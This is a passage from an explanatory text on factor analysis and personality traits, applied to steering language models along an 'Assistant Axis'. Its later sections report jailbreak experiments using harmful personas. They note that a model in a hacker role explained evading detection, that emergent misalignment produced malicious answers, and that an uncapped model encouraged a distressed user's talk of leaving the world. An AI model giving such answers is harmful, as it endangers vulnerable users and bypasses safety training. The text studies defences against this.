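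Swift runs a PCA, keeps the components with eigenvalues above 1, and rotates them, keeping them at right angles. He gets three components that explain 90.7% of the variance and names them compactness, intensity and shortness. When he adds nine more measurements of the same boxes, such as hardness and melting point, he gets five components, which he calls impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length. Compactness and shortness are no longer among them. Armstrong concludes that without a theory stated beforehand, Swift has no way to judge his results.

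Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, blame Swift's technique. Armstrong had required each box to be at least as wide as it was thick and at least as long as it was wide, so the three dimensions were correlated, but Swift used a rotation that assumed uncorrelated factors. Preacher and MacCallum reconstructed the data, chose the number of factors with a scree plot and parallel analysis, and let the factors correlate. They found four factors: thickness, width, length, and a combination of density and cost.

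This is a much better result, and it shows that Armstrong exaggerated the method's failure. But the analysis still doesn't recover how the boxes' properties are related. Volume loads 0.81 on the thickness factor and only 0.17 and 0.13 on the width and length factors, although it is the product of all three dimensions. Density and cost are separate properties, but they share a factor because Swift had only one measurement of cost and the two were correlated in these boxes. The nine metals included gold, which is both dense and expensive. With other metals, density and cost might not have been correlated.

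Swift could have learned more about compactness by sawing a box. Cutting a box changes its thickness, width or length, and its compactness changes as a result. Nobody can change the compactness without changing at least one of these dimensions, so compactness summarises them and isn't a separate cause.

### Three views of personality factors

Psychologists disagree about whether extraversion causes behaviour or only summarizes it. *Trait explanations in personality psychology* (McCrae and Costa, 1995) describes traits as basic dispositions that help to cause a person's habits, attitudes and skills, in interaction with outside influences such as culture. On this view, people who like parties also tend to like conversation because extraversion contributes to both. The explanation is circular if the only evidence for a man's extraversion is that he likes parties and conversation. It avoids circularity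 only if the trait predicts something beyond the ratings it came from.

In Goldberg's view, the factors only describe what observers can see. This is the safest view because it claims the least, but for the same reason it can't be used to work out how to change a person's behaviour.

In *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium*, Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues propose that the correlations come from direct connections between thoughts, feelings and behaviour. The subtitle, "You Can't Like Parties if You Don't Like People", gives an example. Someone who likes people goes to more parties, meets more people there, and may come to like people more. In a reply to critics, *Measurable Like Temperature or Mereological Like Flocking?*, they contrast the view that a trait is a single measurable quantity, like temperature, with the view that it is made up of its parts,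 as a flock is made up of birds.

A network with a connection between every pair of items can reproduce any table of correlations, so we can't use a good fit to choose between these views. The two views do predict different effects when something changes.

| View | Why liking people and liking parties correlate | What should happen if someone is taught to enjoy parties |
|---|---|---|
| Traits are causes | Extraversion increases both | Liking for people stays the same unless extraversion itself has changed |
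| Traits are networks | Each affects the other | Liking for people may increase too |
| Factors are descriptions | The view doesn't say | The view makes no prediction |

Psychologists can test such predictions only roughly, because therapy, drugs and new jobs all change many things about a person at once. Nobody can raise a person's extraversion directly and then rerun the same day without the change. Researchers can do something close to this with a language model by running the same prompt twice, altering the activations in one run, and comparing the answers.

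### Steering along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues added a multiple of the Assistant Axis to each model's activations at a middle layer, at every token. In one experiment, they combined each of 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger, with four prompts and five questions like "Who are you?" Another language model then judged who seemed to be answering.

Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen played a debugger, it normally gave its own name, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities, while Llama's were about evenly split between human and nonhuman. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose. The axis therefore has a fairly clear Assistant end, but the opposite end varies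 with the model and the strength of the steering.

Lu and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They used 1,100 combinations of a harmful persona and a question. Without steering, these produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the rate, mostly through harmless answers rather than refusals. Steering away increased it slightly.

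Some of the steered answers seem harmless mainly because they are vague. When Qwen was playing a hacker and was asked how to evade detection, it described ways to do it without steering. After steering, it recommended encryption, multi-factor authentication and strong passwords. A direction that only made answers more generic might reduce harm in much the same way.

An experiment on base models is better evidence about what the axis represents. Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B towards the Assistant while the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions mentioned supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious purposes less often. Vagueness alone wouldn't explain this change. They suggest that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the original training text, and that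 assistant training later adds associations such as being an AI.

### Activation capping

Constant steering changes the activations even when the model is already behaving like the Assistant. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the projection onto the axis falls below a threshold $\tau$. If $h$ is the activation and $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, then

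$$h' = h - v\,\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

In the earlier two-number example, the calmness direction was (0.8, −0.6), and the average agitated answer was at (2, 5), with a projection of −1.4. Despite its name, capping sets a minimum projection. With a threshold of 3, it adds 4.4 times the direction to the agitated answer, moving it to (5.52, 2.36), where its projection is 3. The average calm answer already has a projection of 3.6, so it doesn't move.

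Lu and colleagues tried different thresholds and ranges of layers in Qwen and Llama. The best settings used the 25th percentile of projections from the role-play data as the threshold, which was close to the default Assistant's average, and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. To check for side effects, they ran four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence.

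Capping reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing performance on the benchmarks. This is impressive for such a simple change, but the original rates were so high that more than a quarter of the jailbreaks would still work. The estimate is also probably somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues tested capping on the same jailbreaks and benchmarks they used to choose its settings.

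Lu and colleagues then applied these settings to several long conversations. In one, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama and talked about leaving the world behind, and the uncapped model encouraged this. With capping, the model recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. They replayed the user's original messages, so the simulated user couldn't respond to the capped model's answers. The settings can work outside the jailbreaks, but there are too few examples to show how often they do.

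In both models, capping along the first component was less effective at reducing harmful responses than capping along the Assistant Axis. Ordinary steering with either direction had similar effects. We would expect this because their cosine similarity is at least 0.71, so adding one unit along either also adds at least 0.71 units along the other.

### Big Five directions

Some directions that detect a trait give researchers little control over it. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (December 2025), Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They recorded the model's activations while it followed descriptions of these characters, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score. The directions cleanly separated adjectives for the two ends of each trait, although the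 regression hadn't used those adjectives.

In the main steering test, the model had to choose the five statements out of ten that suited it best. Five were extraverted, such as "I make friends easily", and five were introverted. Steering along the extraversion direction shifted the choices from one set to the other. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no observable effect. It also seemed to make little difference to open-ended answers, such as those about a difficult decision.

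The forced choice was a fairly easy test, because half of the statements came from the questionnaire that had supplied the trait scores. The open-ended test was less sensitive, since Frising and Balcells judged the answers by reading them, without a numerical score. They also added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Lu and colleagues steered at every token. The weak effect on longer answers could therefore come from the method as much as from the Big Five.

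Frising and Balcells also tried steering with the directions along which the activations varied most, but these did not steer the choices reliably. Lu and colleagues' first component did steer their models. Researchers therefore have to test each high-variance direction to see whether it affects behaviour, because its share of the variance is a poor guide.

### Whether the model uses the direction unaided

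Steering shows that a direction can change a model's behaviour, but not that the direction normally produces that behaviour. Similarly, an electric shock can make a leg kick, but it isn't the usual cause of kicking.

Lu and colleagues' data on unsteered models are more relevant here. The researchers had Qwen answer an unrelated opening question in one of 275 roles, then asked it one of 440 harmful questions. They used ten opening questions for each role. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the second answer was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position on the axis therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. The role also affects harm in other ways, since the angel and the demon are about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gives more harmful answers.

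The pattern was similar in longer conversations. Models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with AI consciousness. The content of the user's latest message predicted the model's position well ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from its previous position ($R^2$ of 0.10). The axis may therefore partly measure what kind of message the model is answering. A message about grief could change both the projection and the tone of the answer without one causing the other.

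Capping is more informative here than ordinary steering because it stops the projection from falling below a typical value. If that fall did not contribute to the jailbreaks, preventing it should have made little difference, unless capping also disturbed something else. Capping greatly reduced harm, which is some evidence that the models use the axis or something that overlaps with it.

Beckmann and Butlin make a stronger claim about persona vectors in general. They call them gateway features, meaning that a model's position along one determines which of many behaviours it can easily produce. Their main evidence is emergent misalignment, in which developers train a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and it starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Training shifts the model along an "evil" direction, and subtracting that direction suppresses the malicious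 answers. This is better evidence than steering alone because ordinary training produced the shift, but it concerns the evil direction rather than the Assistant Axis.

Beckmann and Butlin also expect steering to work in the central layers and fail in late ones, when the course of the response is already set. Lu and colleagues' best capping settings don't fit this prediction well, since they covered layers about 72% to 83% of the way through Qwen and 70% to 89% of the way through Llama. The comparison isn't exact, because Lu and colleagues capped many layers at once and sought the best balance between safety and performance.

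### Controls for a steering experiment

Steering also doesn't show whether an axis is a single cause or a collection of small ones. Suppose a model has 100 features at right angles, each of which controls one minor habit, such as using lists or avoiding slang. A direction of length 1 that combines them equally has a value of 0.1 on each feature, so adding a vector of length 10 along it raises all 100 by 1. The habits then change together, even though only the researcher's vector connects them. Thomson's dice would also rise together if somebody added a point to each one. Researchers could test this by dividing the Assistant Axis into parts, perhaps with a sparse autoencoder, and steering with each part separately. If one small part has nearly the whole effect, a single mechanism becomes more plausible.

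To test whether any disturbance of the same size would reduce harm as much as capping along the Assistant Axis does, researchers could cap the same layers along 100 random directions and count how often harm falls by at least as much. In a space with 5,000 coordinates, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.014 with the axis, so the two barely overlap. Activations may vary much less along a random direction, so researchers should match the size of the change made to the activations, not only the percentile used as the threshold. This comparison matters because the unnamed direction in the adapter study predicted behaviour no better than a random one did.

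Comparing the Assistant Axis with neighbouring directions is a harder test. If a vector for formality, seriousness or refusal reduced harmful answers as much as the axis does, the effect wouldn't be specific to the Assistant. Researchers could also remove from the axis whatever it shares with each of these vectors and steer with the remainder. The first component is also a neighbouring direction, and it works less well for capping, which is some evidence that the exact direction matters.

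To test whether the effect extends beyond the data used to tune it, researchers should choose the layers and thresholds on one set of jailbreaks and benchmarks, then report results on another. The second set should include jailbreaks that don't ask the model to play a character, and benchmarks on which a more cautious Assistant might do worse, such as fiction writing. These tests still couldn't show whether the original list of 275 roles was complete. Steering along the Assistant Axis could work perfectly even if the list missed another direction that affects harm just as strongly.
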